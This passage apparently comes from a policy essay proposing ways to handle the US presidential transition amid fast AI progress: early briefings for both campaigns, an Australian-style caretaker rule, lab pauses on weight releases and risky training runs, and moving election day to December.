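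Briefings could begin in the summer, once the parties have chosen their nominees. Officials could prepare a single list of the government's agreements with labs, the results of its tests and the decisions likely to arise before the inauguration. Both campaigns would receive it, so nobody would have to predict the winner. The main drawback is a greater risk of leaks.

A caretaker rule like Australia's would go further. After the election, the outgoing president would avoid irreversible decisions about AI unless the president-elect agreed or an emergency required them. The labs could make a matching promise not to release weights or begin their riskiest training runs before 20 January. They would lose at least 74 days of progress. If a foreign rival kept working at a multiplier of 10, it could make two years of progress in that time, more than the American lead of about seven months. A caretaker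 rule is much easier to accept if China has agreed to a similar limit or is clearly still working at the old pace.

Congress could also shorten the wait by passing an ordinary law to move election day from November to December. Moving the inauguration would require a constitutional amendment. Britain changes its prime minister the day after a decisive election, but a British opposition already has a team of prospective ministers, and most senior officials stay in their jobs. An American president has to fill about 4,000 posts, and the states need time for recounts. An election in early December would cut the wait to about six weeks, or a little over a year of progress at a multiplier of 10, but the new team would have a month less to prepare after the vote.
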